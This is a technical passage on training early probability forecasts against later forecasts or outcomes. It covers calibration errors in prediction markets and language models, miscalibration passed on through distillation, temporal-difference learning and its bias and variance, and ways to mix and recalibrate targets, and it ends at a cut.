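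How a developer combines trades into a single target can also matter. In Kalshi's political markets, Le found a slope of 1.19 for trades of one contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. Weighting trades by size instead of counting each one once raised the political slope by an average of 0.33. A simple average of recent trades may therefore be a better target than a volume-weighted price, at least on Kalshi. On Polymarket, the difference was only 0.08 and changed sign between horizons.

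These slopes exclude prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents. The Polymarket returns that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measured give a rough idea of the errors in these tails. When every market counts equally, purchases below 10 cents lost money and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.28 percent. These returns imply a true probability of about 4.7 percent at a price of 5 cents and about 95.3 percent at 95 cents. Even the returns weighted by money spent imply errors of no more than about one percentage point. Such errors are minor under the Brier score, but the log score is more sensitive to them.

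Some price errors have the same direction early and late in a market, so news that arrives in between can't cancel them. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* reports that in Polymarket's daily temperature markets, unlikely outcomes are overpriced well before settlement, and likely outcomes are overpriced in the last 1 to 12 hours, when the error is nearly ten times as large. A model trained on these prices would therefore learn forecasts that are too high.

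The evidence on sports markets is more mixed. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites an analysis of 300,000 Kalshi contracts that found the usual overpricing of unlikely outcomes, but also studies of baseball and hockey betting that found the reverse. It also found that calibration in sports prediction markets doesn't improve or worsen steadily as resolution approaches. A correction estimated from one sport and one horizon may well be wrong for another, which limits how far a developer can recalibrate prices before using them.

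### Errors in language models' forecasts

Language models have shown much larger calibration errors than most markets. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 resolved Kalshi questions and found calibration errors from 0.120, for Claude Opus 4.5, to 0.395, for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, which it describes as systematic overconfidence. Kimi-K2's Brier score was 0.347, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 0.5 every time. If overconfidence only stretches the log-odds, much of it could cancel over a long gap between the two forecasts, but we can't determine this from unsigned errors.

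*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured signed error, the forecast minus the outcome. All three models overestimated the probability of events when they forecast between 0.3 and 0.7. Events they put at about 50 percent usually happened less than half the time. This is closer to a constant upward bias than to stretched log-odds, so it is the more worrying finding for training. The evidence is thin in places, though, with only three questions in one forecast range for one model. All three models were also considerably less accurate than the Metaculus community forecast.

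Newer models are more accurate. Gu and colleagues compared 94,453 forecasts by 18 models with Kalshi and Polymarket prices at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol slightly outscored the market, by 0.003 to 0.008, while two versions of GPT-5.5 with different prompts scored about 0.006 below it. A score gap doesn't show whether forecasts are biased or uninformed, so a model that matches the market overall could still be a worse target on some topics. They also found that some models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, were right less often the further their forecasts were from the market price. A developer using such a model for later forecasts might want to check its largest disagreements with the market first.

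The largest directional bias comes from a model forecasting its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its probabilities averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only 9. An earlier forecaster trained on these probabilities would be 0.51 too high on average. The estimates still carried information, because a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71 percent of the time. Self-assessment in mathematics is a special case, and we shouldn't expect errors this large in forecasts of world events.

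The outcomes used to measure such errors can be wrong too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cites a report that 1 to 5 percent of questions were resolved wrongly when a search-based language model looked up the outcomes. If 3 percent of labels are flipped at random, an event with probability 0.3 has an average label of 0.312. This bias is slightly larger than the error from the forecaster who doubles her log-odds after large news.

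### How miscalibration passes from teacher to student

None of these studies trained an early forecaster on the later forecasts they measured. The closest experimental evidence comes from distillation. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) lowered a teacher model's confidence without changing its accuracy by dividing its raw outputs, the scores it converts into probabilities, by 1.5. For a yes-or-no event, this would divide the log-odds by 1.5. They then trained student models on the original and the softened probabilities for CIFAR-100 images, and measured the part of the calibration error that comes from overconfidence.

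| Teacher and student | Teacher, original | Teacher, softened | Student of original | Student of softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 11.2% | 2.4% | 11.1% | 2.9% |
| ResNet32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 16.9% | 8.5% |

In both pairs, reducing the teacher's overconfidence by 8 to 9 points reduced the student's by about as much. This fits the one-step rule. Teacher and student see the same image, so no news arrives between their forecasts that could cancel the teacher's errors. The second student was also more overconfident than its teacher, so some of its overconfidence must have come from another source, possibly the true labels, which had a weight of 0.1 in the training loss.

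Kim and colleagues also trained two students on each of 17 teachers. The teacher's calibration error explained 90 to 92 percent of the variation in student accuracy, and the teacher's own accuracy explained 56 to 68 percent. The 17 teachers differed in other ways, so the softening experiment is better evidence that calibration itself matters.

Other work on distillation mostly agrees. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) argues that softening a teacher's probabilities may not be enough, because its mistaken peaks can remain and reach the student. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) found that well-calibrated teachers passed on their calibration, and that mixup, which trains on blends of two images, partly protected students of overconfident teachers. So a student doesn't have to inherit all of its teacher's errors if another part of its training counteracts them.

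Rounding the later forecast to "yes" or "no" adds further error to the earlier one. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared language models trained on a teacher's full probabilities with models trained only on its top choice. When the models trained on full probabilities were confident, their confidence matched the teacher's. The models trained on the top choice were more confident than the teacher at every confidence level, except with the largest teachers. A developer who rounds a later forecast of 0.7 to "yes" should expect similar overconfidence.

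In all but one of these experiments, teacher and student have the same information. The exception is *The Illusion of Certainty*, in which Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that teaches itself, where the copy acting as teacher also sees extra material such as a worked solution. They prove that under squared error, the best prediction of the teacher's success probability from the question alone is the student's true success rate. The averaging rule applies here too, with the extra material taking the place of news.

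They also show that if the extra material is chosen because it helps, the target is too high on average. The one-step rule requires news to arrive in the training data as often as it does in the world, and this kind of selection changes how often it arrives. Suppose a developer keeps only questions that newspapers were still covering a month later, and that good news attracts coverage. If half of the remaining questions had good news instead of a third, a perfect later forecaster's targets would average 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4 instead of 0.3. Checking the later forecasts for errors wouldn't reveal the problem, because each one is correct.

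Zhang and colleagues tested two such methods on two models and two kinds of task. The models' stated confidence rose in all eight cases. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, one method raised it from 90 to 97 percent. Accuracy rose by more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in every case, from 59 to 48 points in that example, although the paper presents the result as distillation making overconfidence worse. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of selected material, because its loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the student's probabilities first. For a yes-or-no event, that loss trains the student toward the average of the targets' log-odds, which creates overconfidence even when the targets are unbiased.

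Replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's measured success rate, while keeping the rest of the method, narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight cases. On science questions, Qwen3-8B went from 48 points overconfident to 12 points underconfident. The other model, Olmo-3-7B, still had gaps of 8 to 23 points, so correcting the target removed only part of the overconfidence.

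## Chains of forecasts and targets from the same model

A developer who has no market or crowd to supply the later forecast can get it from the model being trained. The model forecasts an event in March and again in April, after reading a month of news, and training moves the March forecast toward the April one. Training a forecast toward another forecast by the same model is called bootstrapping. In a longer series, each forecast's target is the next forecast, and the last forecast's target is the resolved outcome. Training a whole series this way is called temporal-difference (TD) learning. Sutton (1988) named the method and gave the first proofs about it in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, although Arthur Samuel had used a version in a checkers program in 1959.

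### The algorithm

In an example from Sutton, a weather forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50 percent chance on Monday and 75 percent on Tuesday. Temporal-difference (TD) learning raises the forecasts made on days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available. Training on outcomes can't change them until Saturday, and may then raise or lower them depending on whether it rains.

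Write the forecasts as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and the outcome as y. Training on outcomes with squared error changes each parameter of the model by

learning rate × (y − pₜ) × (the parameter's effect on pₜ).

The simplest form of TD learning replaces y with pₜ₊₁, except at the last step, where the target is still y. The two methods are related, because the gap between a forecast and the outcome is the sum of all the revisions in between:

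y − pₜ = (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) + (pₜ₊₂ − pₜ₊₁) + … + (y − pₙ).

Outcome training counts all these revisions in full, while the simplest TD method counts only the first. Sutton defined a family of methods between the two, called TD(λ), in which the first revision counts in full, the second has weight λ, the third λ², and so on. Setting λ to 0 gives the simplest method. He proved that, for linear models, TD(1) makes the same changes as outcome training.

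All the forecasts in a chain must be about the same event. For a rolling question, such as whether it will rain a week from today, Monday's and Tuesday's seven-day forecasts are about different days, so Tuesday's can't be the target for Monday's. Sutton solves this by training forecasts at every lead time from one to seven days. Tuesday's six-day forecast is then the target for Monday's seven-day forecast, and outcomes directly train only the one-day forecasts.

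### The random walk

Sutton tested the method on a problem with known answers. Seven positions, A to G, lie in a row. A walk starts at D and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A, which counts as 0, or G, which counts as 1. The task is to forecast, from each position, the probability that the walk will end at G. The correct probabilities for B to F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

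Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each, and trained on every set with seven values of λ from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, he repeated each training set until the forecasts stopped changing. The average error was lowest for TD(0) and highest for outcome training. Outcome training minimises the squared error on the training set, but ten walks contain a lot of chance variation, and it fits that too. TD(0) converges to the forecasts that would be right if the share of moves from each position to each neighbour were the same in the world as in the training set. Sutton proved this for any process in which the next state depends only on the current one, provided the model is linear and can adjust its forecast for each state separately.

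In the second experiment, each method saw the ten walks only once. Outcome training was still worst at every learning rate, but the best λ was now about 0.3, because TD(0) passes information back slowly. Suppose all forecasts start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the first walk is D, E, F, G. TD(0) raises F to 0.55 and leaves D and E unchanged, since their targets were also 0.5. A second identical walk raises E to 0.505, and D doesn't change until the third. Sutton suggested working backward when the whole sequence is available, updating F first and then training E on the new F. A developer with an archive of resolved questions could do the same.

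### Where the saving comes from

In the running example, a later forecast is worth about 2.6 outcomes if it is correct. In a chain, though, the model also has to learn the later forecast from outcomes, so the saving can disappear.

Suppose a company has applied for a licence 300 times. A preliminary review went badly for 200 applications, of which 20 succeeded, and well for 100, of which 70 succeeded. TD learning sets the forecast to 0.1 after a bad review and 0.7 after a good one, and sets the forecast before the review to (2/3) × 0.1 + (1/3) × 0.7 = 0.3. Averaging the outcomes directly also gives 90/300 = 0.3. The two methods would agree for any other counts too, so the chain of forecasts is no improvement on averaging the outcomes.

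Now suppose that the 300 applications come from ten companies, with 30 each, and that the chance of success after a review doesn't depend on the company. With only its own outcomes to go on, the forecast for one company has a variance of 0.21/30 = 0.0070. TD learning still has to estimate from 30 applications how often that company gets a good review, but it can use all 300 to learn what a good review means. The variance is then about

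0.08/30 + 0.13/300 = 0.0031,

which is 44 percent as large. The 0.08 is the variance due to news and the 0.13 is the remaining chance, as before. The chain pools outcomes from different histories that pass through the same intermediate state, and this is the source of its advantage.

| Companies sharing the two review results | Error variance relative to outcomes | Outcomes per target |
|---|---|---|
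| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 2.6 |

Adding links to the chain can increase the maximum number of outcomes one target is worth. With the two-week hint from the earlier sequence of dates as an extra link, and enough pooling at every later stage, that maximum could be as high as 10.5.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, prove the general result. They consider a process with finitely many states, in which the next state depends only on the current one and every history eventually ends. The learner has a fixed set of independent histories and keeps a separate estimate for each state. For a given starting state, as the number of histories grows, the squared error of TD learning divided by that of averaging outcomes approaches a weighted average of shares. There is one share for each state that can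 follow the starting state, equal to the fraction of all visits to that later state that come from histories that passed through the starting state first. States that are visited often and have a large variance in the next step get more weight. For the ten companies, the formula gives (0.08 × 1 + 0.13 × 0.1)/0.21 = 0.44 again.

For Sutton's random walk, the same formula gives 0.52 for B and F, 0.75 for C and E, and 1 for D. Every walk starts at D, so there are no other histories that could add information about what happens after it. With many walks, TD learning therefore has no advantage at D over averaging one outcome per walk, and it helps most at the positions that the fewest walks reach.

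Cheikhi and Russo illustrate pooling with a shop that wants to know which of 100 web page designs sells most. Every design leads to the same checkout page, where only some visitors complete the purchase. Suppose each design has 1,000 visitors, 5 percent click to buy and 10 percent of those complete the purchase. Each design then has about five sales, and a sales rate estimated from those sales alone has a standard error of 45 percent of the true value. If the shop instead multiplies each design's own click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, estimated from all 5,000 people who clicked, the standard error falls to about 14 percent.

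They also ran a simulation with 120 layers of five states each and random moves from each layer to the next. With 2,000 histories, TD learning had about one-fifth of the squared error of averaging outcomes. For the difference in value between two starting states, the error was up to 100 times smaller. Two histories that reach the same state share the estimate for everything after it, so any mistake in that estimate cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. This could help someone who cares more about how the chances of an event differ between two policies than about the level of either forecast. In another simulation, histories from different starts stayed separate until a chosen step. The gain from TD learning shrank as that step came later, and disappeared when the histories met only at the end.

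### When pooling causes bias

Pooling assumes that the histories are alike from the shared state onward. Suppose one of the ten companies succeeds after 90 percent of its good reviews, while the average over all ten is still 70 percent. Its true early probability is about 0.37, but TD learning gives it 0.30. Sutton described an extreme case in which a board position usually leads to defeat but always leads to victory when it follows a particular position. If the learner's representation of the later position doesn't include the earlier one, a TD method may do worse than outcome training.

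Adding the company's name to the state would remove this bias, but in a table it would also end the pooling, since no two companies would share a state. Cheikhi and Russo call the right balance an open question. The same tradeoff affects the advice to give the later forecaster everything the early one saw. A language model that follows this advice can still pool, because it may treat companies alike even when it sees their names. How much it pools depends on how it generalises, which we can't determine from a theorem about tables. Cheikhi and Russo also warn that, for simpler models that can't represent every state separately, the main guarantee for TD learning is that it converges to an approximation with a larger squared error than outcome training reaches, even if many people expect it to converge sooner.

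### When the targets keep changing

Cheikhi and Russo's learner computes all its estimates from one fixed dataset. In practice, a model usually trains on a stream of new data, and its targets change as it learns. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction Using Control Variates* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) studies a case closer to practice. In each round, the learner draws a batch of short histories from every state and updates all its estimates at once, using the previous round's estimates as targets.

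Bootstrapping can add noise here as well as remove it. If the estimates start out exactly right, the first update makes them worse because it relies on a finite sample. Pan and Schölkopf prove that after many rounds the variance is no larger than that of averaging outcomes over the same number of complete histories. The two variances can be equal. If all the histories in a batch lead to the same next state, their targets share the error in that state's old estimate, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If they lead to different states with unrelated errors, the errors partly cancel.

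A simulation with eight states in a ring shows the difference. The learner drew eight histories per state in each of 2,500 rounds, with random actions and rewards. When each step always led to the next state, TD learning ended with the same error as averaging outcomes, whether it looked 4, 16 or 64 steps ahead. When the process had a 25 percent chance of staying in the same state, TD learning's error fell, and looking fewer steps ahead gave the lowest final error. For forecasting, this suggests taking a batch's targets from many later situations, because a hundred early forecasts trained on the same April forecast would share any error in it.

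These results also concern tables. Pan and Schölkopf assume fresh, independent samples for every state, and say it is unclear how far their findings extend to more realistic sampling. They discount later values by a factor of 0.99 per step. Discounting is wrong for a chain of probability forecasts, because it would turn 0.30 into 0.27 over ten steps.

### How errors add up along a chain

A forecast trained on a single later forecast inherits that forecast's average error. In a chain, each forecast inherits the error of the next one, plus any new error made in producing the target. Without discounting, the inherited errors do not shrink as they pass along the chain.

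Suppose the software that reads the model's answers rounds them up, which adds 0.01 to each target on average. The model then learns to make the forecast one step before the first rounded target 0.01 too high. The software rounds that forecast up as well, so the one before it ends up 0.02 too high. After ten such steps the error is 0.10, and the model forecasts 0.40 for an event with probability 0.30. This worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, a hundred times as much as a single rounding does. Errors that average zero at each step don't accumulate. An error in the final label enters only once, so if the recorded outcomes are 0.01 too high on average, every forecast in the chain is 0.01 too high, however many steps there are.

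Overconfidence compounds with each step of the chain. A developer might average several answers from the model, then extremize the average by multiplying its log-odds by 1.1 before using it as a target. If no news arrives, the forecast for an event with probability 0.30 is 0.283 after one step and 0.203 after five. After ten steps, the log-odds are 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59 times too large and the forecast is 0.10. For an event with probability 0.70, the forecast after ten steps is 0.90. A developer who tested only a single step could easily miss a factor as small as 1.1.

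News that could move the forecast either way reduces the accumulated error, as it does for a single step. In the sequence used earlier, the probability moves from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.5, then to 0.1 or 0.7, then to 0.02 or 0.98, and finally to the outcome. Three of the four targets are forecasts. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.1 at each of those three steps gives an early forecast of 0.277, compared with 0.245 for three such steps without news. Daily forecasts on a slow-moving question therefore accumulate more error, because the chain has many links with little news in each. If the error comes from the way the developer produces each target, as in these examples, forecasting monthly instead of daily reduces it but increases the label variance per target.

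### Agreement with itself is not enough

If a model answers 0.5 to every question at every date, its earlier forecasts always match its later ones, so training only on its later forecasts would never change it. The same is true of a model that always answers 0. Under cross-entropy, the model that always answers 0 would even appear better than the one that always answers 0.5, with a loss of 0 instead of 0.693, because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the target.

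Samuel's checkers program adjusted its evaluation of each position toward that of the next, but never trained the evaluation of the last position on the result of the game. Samuel recognised that a function giving every position the same value would satisfy this procedure. To discourage this, he included a fixed term for the number of pieces each side had, but Sutton points out that training could make the adjustable terms cancel it. During long periods of self-play the program sometimes got worse. Samuel found that setting its largest weight to zero got it improving again, and he thought this freed it from a local optimum. Sutton suggests that the program may instead have been stuck with evaluations that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning.

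Constant answers are easy to spot, but a chain can also respond to news, be self-consistent and still be wrong at every date. Suppose that a model starts the running example at 0.5 and weighs the news correctly, and that training changes only its starting point. Its later forecasts average 0.419, which becomes the new starting point. Later forecasts from there average 0.371, and further rounds give 0.342, 0.326 and 0.316, approaching the right answer of 0.3 without using any resolved outcomes. This works because bad news does arrive two times in three and the model updates on it correctly.

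Suppose the model moves its log-odds twice as far as the news justifies. Training settles at an early forecast of 0.334, with later forecasts of 0.033 after bad news and 0.937 after good news. The later forecasts average 0.334, as the averaging rule requires, so checking the revisions would reveal no error. The correct forecasts are 0.3 early, 0.1 after bad news and 0.7 after good news. Only outcomes would show that the event happens 10 percent of the time after bad news, instead of 3 percent.

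Not every question needs an outcome. If one question in ten has resolved and the rest are similar, the final forecast on each unresolved question has no target and adds nothing to the loss, so the resolved questions still determine what the model learns, only more slowly. But the resolved questions may not be similar to the rest. Among questions asking whether something will happen by 2035, most of those resolved so far are ones where it has already happened. Training only on finished chains would teach the model that such events nearly always happen. Including the unfinished chains, with the latest forecast as their target, avoids this, but those forecasts then depend on what the model has learned from other kinds of question.

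Apart from averaging out random variation, training on a second forecast by the same model helps only if that forecast draws on something the first one lacked. Suppose a model given the same question and information answers 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. Training it to match its second answers leads it to answer 0.3 every time. If 0.3 is right, this improves the expected Brier score by 0.01, the variance of the answers, and more rounds add nothing. If the right answer is 0.5, the model is still 0.2 too low. A second forecast can be better if it uses another month of news, a document the first pass didn't have, or a calculation the first pass didn't carry out, but not merely because it was made later.

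### Why the target stays fixed during an update

When the same model produces both the early forecast p and the later forecast q, training can reduce the squared error (p − q)² by moving p toward q or q toward p. Moving q toward p would be a mistake, because q is based on more information. TD methods prevent this by treating q as a constant when computing the gradient. Researchers call the result a semi-gradient because it is only part of the gradient of the loss.

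Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, studied the alternative, the residual gradient, which differentiates through both forecasts. Averaged over the news, the loss is

(p − q̄)² + Var(q),

where q̄ is the average later forecast. The semi-gradient ignores the second term, but the residual gradient reduces it by making later forecasts respond less to news. In the running example, with equal weight on the early step and the final step to the outcome, the minimum is at later forecasts of 0.2 and 0.5 instead of 0.1 and 0.7. The model stops halfway between its early forecast and the right answer.

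The early forecast is still 0.3 in that case, but not in general. Suppose a second company has the same number of applications but gets good reviews two times in three instead of one in three, so that its true early probability is 0.5. The residual gradient then leads to early forecasts of 0.347 and 0.453 instead of 0.3 and 0.5. With two independent samples of next month's news for the same question, one could correct for the extra term by multiplying the two gaps, (p − q₁)(p − q₂), instead of squaring one. This is possible in a computer game, where the same month can be run twice, but real forecasting provides only one sample.

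According to *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the residual gradient has the advantage of converging to a local minimum under mild conditions, whereas most semi-gradient methods can diverge when the model is nonlinear or when states appear in the training data in different proportions than the process produces.

A model with one parameter, w, shows how this could happen to a forecaster. Its log-odds are w for the early forecast and 2w for the later one, on events with a true probability of 0.5, so the right value of w is 0. If w is slightly above 0, the later forecast is higher than the early one. Training the early forecast on the later one raises w, which raises the later forecast even more. Without outcomes, both drift toward 1. Training the later forecast on outcomes moves w back toward 0 on average, and near 0 the average effect of one outcome is four times as large as that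 of one early update. The chain is therefore stable unless early updates outnumber outcomes by more than four to one. A developer with few resolved questions and many open ones could easily exceed that ratio, though the threshold in a real model would be different and hard to calculate.

Sutton noted that if the model's parameters change between one forecast and the next, part of the difference between the forecasts comes from the training and not from new evidence, which in extreme cases can make learning unstable. He recommended computing both forecasts with the same parameters. Many later systems go further and take their targets from a separate copy of the model that changes slowly. If the copy keeps 99 percent of its old parameters at each update and takes 1 percent from the model in training, it needs about 69 updates to close half the distance to a new value. This makes the target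 steadier but doesn't remove a bias, because the copy eventually catches up with the model. In the one-parameter example, it would slow the drift without stopping it.

### A test in intensive care

In *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit using Temporal Difference Learning*, Frost, Li and Harris (2024) compared TD learning with outcome training. They trained neural networks to estimate a patient's risk of death, using up to a week of measurements and treatments. The data came from about 65,000 patients at a Boston hospital, a tenth of whom were held back for testing. A second test used 21,000 patients in Salzburg.

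In the TD version, the target was the estimate from the first measurement taken at least 24 hours later. A copy of the model that changed slowly under the 99 percent rule computed this estimate. If there was no measurement between 24 and 48 hours later, the target was whether the patient died within 28 days. The comparison models had the same architecture but were trained directly on death within 1, 3, 7, 14 or 28 days.

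Frost and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | TD learning | Best outcome-trained model | Model trained on 28-day deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, death within 1 day | 0.874 | 0.901 | 0.833 |
| Boston, death within 28 days | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.796 |
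| Salzburg, death within 1 day | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.783 |
| Salzburg, death within 28 days | 0.788 | 0.692 | 0.688 |

Outcome training was better for predicting deaths within a day, when little can happen between the forecast and the outcome. TD learning was better at 28 days, and its lead was larger at the second hospital. In Boston, the outcome-trained model that best predicted 28-day deaths was the one trained on 3-day deaths, and in Salzburg it was the one trained on 1-day deaths. Both slightly outperformed the model trained on 28-day deaths. This fits Frost and colleagues' explanation that distant outcomes are noisy and the models overfit to them. Every measurement in a patient's stay has much the same 28-day label, so there are far fewer separate outcomes than training examples.

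The comparison isn't perfectly matched because no model was trained directly on the TD model's outcome. That outcome was death within 28 days of the last measurement before the end of the stay, while for the other models the period started at the measurement used for the forecast. Frost and colleagues also tried minimum gaps between forecast and target of 4 to 120 hours. They chose 24 hours because it did best overall, although 48 hours did better for deaths within 7 and 28 days.

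Using AUROC is a more serious limitation for someone who needs probabilities, because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Multiplying every forecast's log-odds by 2.59 would turn a risk of 0.30 into 0.10 and leave the AUROC unchanged. Frost and colleagues didn't report calibration or Brier scores, so their models could have had the kind of error that builds up along a chain, and these results wouldn't show it.

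## Combining later forecasts with resolved outcomes

Most training sets contain some questions that have resolved and others that have only a later forecast. The best way to combine the noisy outcomes with the possibly biased forecasts depends on how large the bias is and how many similar questions there are.

### When a biased target beats outcomes

When later forecasts in the running example run 0.05 too high, they beat outcomes only with fewer than 52 questions. The general rule comes from comparing two averages. Suppose there are N similar questions, each with its own news, and the later forecaster reports q = r + b, with the same error b every time. The average of her forecasts has an expected squared error of

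b² + Var(r)/N.

For the average of the N outcomes it is

Var(r)/N + E[r(1 − r)]/N.

The variance due to news is the same in both and cancels. Later forecasts are therefore the better target when

N < E[r(1 − r)] / b².

Halving the bias quadruples the break-even number of questions. In the example, where E[r(1 − r)] is 0.13, a bias of 0.01 gives a break-even number of 1,300.

N is the number of questions that the model treats as alike. This number is hard to estimate for a language model, so the formula is more useful for comparing kinds of question. Daily temperatures and monthly inflation figures soon produce enough outcomes to make a biased forecast unnecessary, but presidential elections don't.

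The best target date also depends on N, because later forecasts tend to be less biased and more variable. The next table shows this for the forecaster who wrongly starts from 0.5 instead of 0.3 but weighs all later evidence correctly. It gives the expected squared error from averaging N of her forecasts, or N outcomes.

| Target | Bias | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
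| Her forecast on the early date | 0.200 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| Her forecast one month later | 0.119 | 0.1049 | 0.0323 | 0.0187 | 0.0150 |
| Her forecast on the last day | 0.021 | 0.1853 | 0.0374 | 0.0097 | 0.0023 |
| Resolved outcome | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.0420 | 0.0105 | 0.0021 |

The best target moves down one row with each step to the right.

Lee and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation of their SpaceX question. The simulation uses market estimates of three probabilities: π for a successful test in February, and β and α for the flight after a good or a bad test. Each estimate has a systematic error and a random error. The December price depends on all three estimates, but the February price doesn't depend on the estimate of π, because the test result is known by then. They averaged N December prices, N February prices and N outcomes, and compared each average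 with the true December probability.

December prices gave the best estimate when N was small, and outcomes did when N was large. The more biased the prices were, the smaller the N at which outcomes became best. February prices could be best for moderate N, particularly when the market's estimate of π was poor. Suppose traders know that α is 0.1 and β is 0.7 but think that π is 1/2 instead of 1/3. The December price is then 0.4, which is 0.1 too high, while February prices are 0.1 or 0.7 and average 0.3. February prices give a better estimate than December prices when there are more than 8 questions, and outcomes never give a better estimate than February prices.

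This simulation, from a position paper, averages numbers and doesn't train a model. Lee and colleagues chose the noise levels to illustrate different cases. The simulation supports the logic of the trade-off, but developers can't use it to estimate how biased real prices are.

Lee and colleagues also argue for using the model's own later prediction for questions that no market covers, because that prediction can draw on what has happened since the question date. They warn that a weak model's later predictions may be too noisy to help.

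One of their suggestions could do harm because it selects questions by their later price, which changes the average target. They propose using a later price in place of the outcome when it is well away from the early price and close to 0 or 1, provided that the market is well calibrated. If a developer kept only later forecasts within 0.2 of 0 or 1, the running example would lose every case of good news, and the model would learn 0.1 instead of 0.3. Choosing the target date in advance and keeping every question is safer.

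### Mixing the two targets

When a question has both a later forecast and an outcome, training can use a weighted average of the two,

(1 − w)q + wy.

Lee and colleagues recommend using prices alongside outcomes, because a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market. One method they list adds a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's forecast and the price. Combining this penalty with cross-entropy loss on the outcome is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the outcome and the price, but only if the price is the first argument of the divergence.

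With q = r + b, the mixed target has a bias of (1 − w)b. Its label variance is

Var(r) + w² · E[r(1 − r)],

because the outcome brings in the remaining chance only in proportion to its weight. Adding the squared bias to the variance divided by N, and minimising over w, gives

w = b² / (b² + E[r(1 − r)]/N).

For b = 0.05 and N = 100, the best weight on the outcome is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0013) = 0.66. The expected squared error is then 0.0017, compared with 0.0021 for outcomes alone and 0.0033 for later forecasts alone. At the break-even number of 52 questions, the best weight is one half, and the error is 31 percent lower than with either target alone. With 1,000 questions, the best weight is 0.95.

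The weight doesn't need to be exact. With 100 questions, any w between 0.32 and 1 does better than outcomes alone. This tolerance matters because the developer has to estimate b from the average of y − q on resolved questions, which has a standard error of √(E[r(1 − r)]/N). At the break-even point, the bias is only as large as this standard error. It reaches two standard errors with four times as many questions, or 208 for b = 0.05, when the best weight on outcomes is already 0.8. A developer who relies on later forecasts until their bias is statistically significant will therefore switch too late.

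Temporal-difference learning uses the same kind of mixture. With one later forecast between the early forecast and the outcome, the TD(λ) target is

p + (q − p) + λ(y − q) = (1 − λ)q + λy,

so λ is the same as w. In a longer chain, the outcome's weight shrinks with every intermediate forecast. With 30 daily forecasts in between, λ = 0.9 gives the outcome a weight of only 0.04, and a weight of 0.66 requires λ = 0.986. The bias also behaves differently in a chain. A market's bias doesn't depend on the model's training, but a model's own later forecasts can improve as it learns, which favours a smaller λ as training goes on.

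### Recalibrating the later forecast

A mixed target only dilutes the bias. If enough questions have resolved, a developer can try to remove it by replacing q with the frequency at which events happen when the later forecaster reports q. A common way to estimate this is to fit

log-odds of the event = a + c · (log-odds of q)

to resolved questions. The slopes that Le measured for Kalshi prices are estimates of c. For the forecaster who doubles her log-odds, a = 0 and c = 0.5 recover r exactly. With 100 resolved questions like the running example, the standard error of c is about 0.09, so an error of this size is easy to find.

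Some forecasters instead use a fixed correction, which requires no resolved questions. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, for example, includes a method that doubles a crowd's average log-odds, much as Witkowski and colleagues did for their proxy.

Recalibration doesn't guarantee an unbiased target. The forecaster who always answers 0.5 on questions whose true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 is already calibrated, so recalibration leaves her forecasts unchanged.

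Recalibration can even bias targets that were noisy but unbiased. Suppose half the questions have a true probability of 0.3 and half 0.7, no news arrives, and the later forecaster's answers are 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. She reports 0.1 or 0.5 on the first kind of question and 0.5 or 0.9 on the second. Events she puts at 0.1 happen 30 percent of the time, those at 0.5 happen half the time, and those at 0.9 happen 70 percent of the time. Recalibration therefore changes the targets for the first kind of question to 0.3 and 0.5. A model trained on them would learn their average, 0.4, instead of the true 0.3 it would have learned from the original forecasts.

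Adding the log-odds of the early forecast p to the fit solves both problems if p is accurate. In the last example, the fit would give q no weight and return 0.3 or 0.7. It would also correct the forecaster who reads the news but has lost the early evidence. When the early probability is 0.2, adding its log-odds to those of her 0.9 or 0.1 gives the correct probabilities, 0.69 and 0.03. When p is still poor, a developer can use other early information in the fit, such as the question's topic.

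A single slope may also be too simple because people's errors depend on the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If later forecasts share this pattern, a slope fitted to all questions would average two opposite errors. A fit that includes both p and q could let the correction depend on the size of the revision.

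### Adding back the average error

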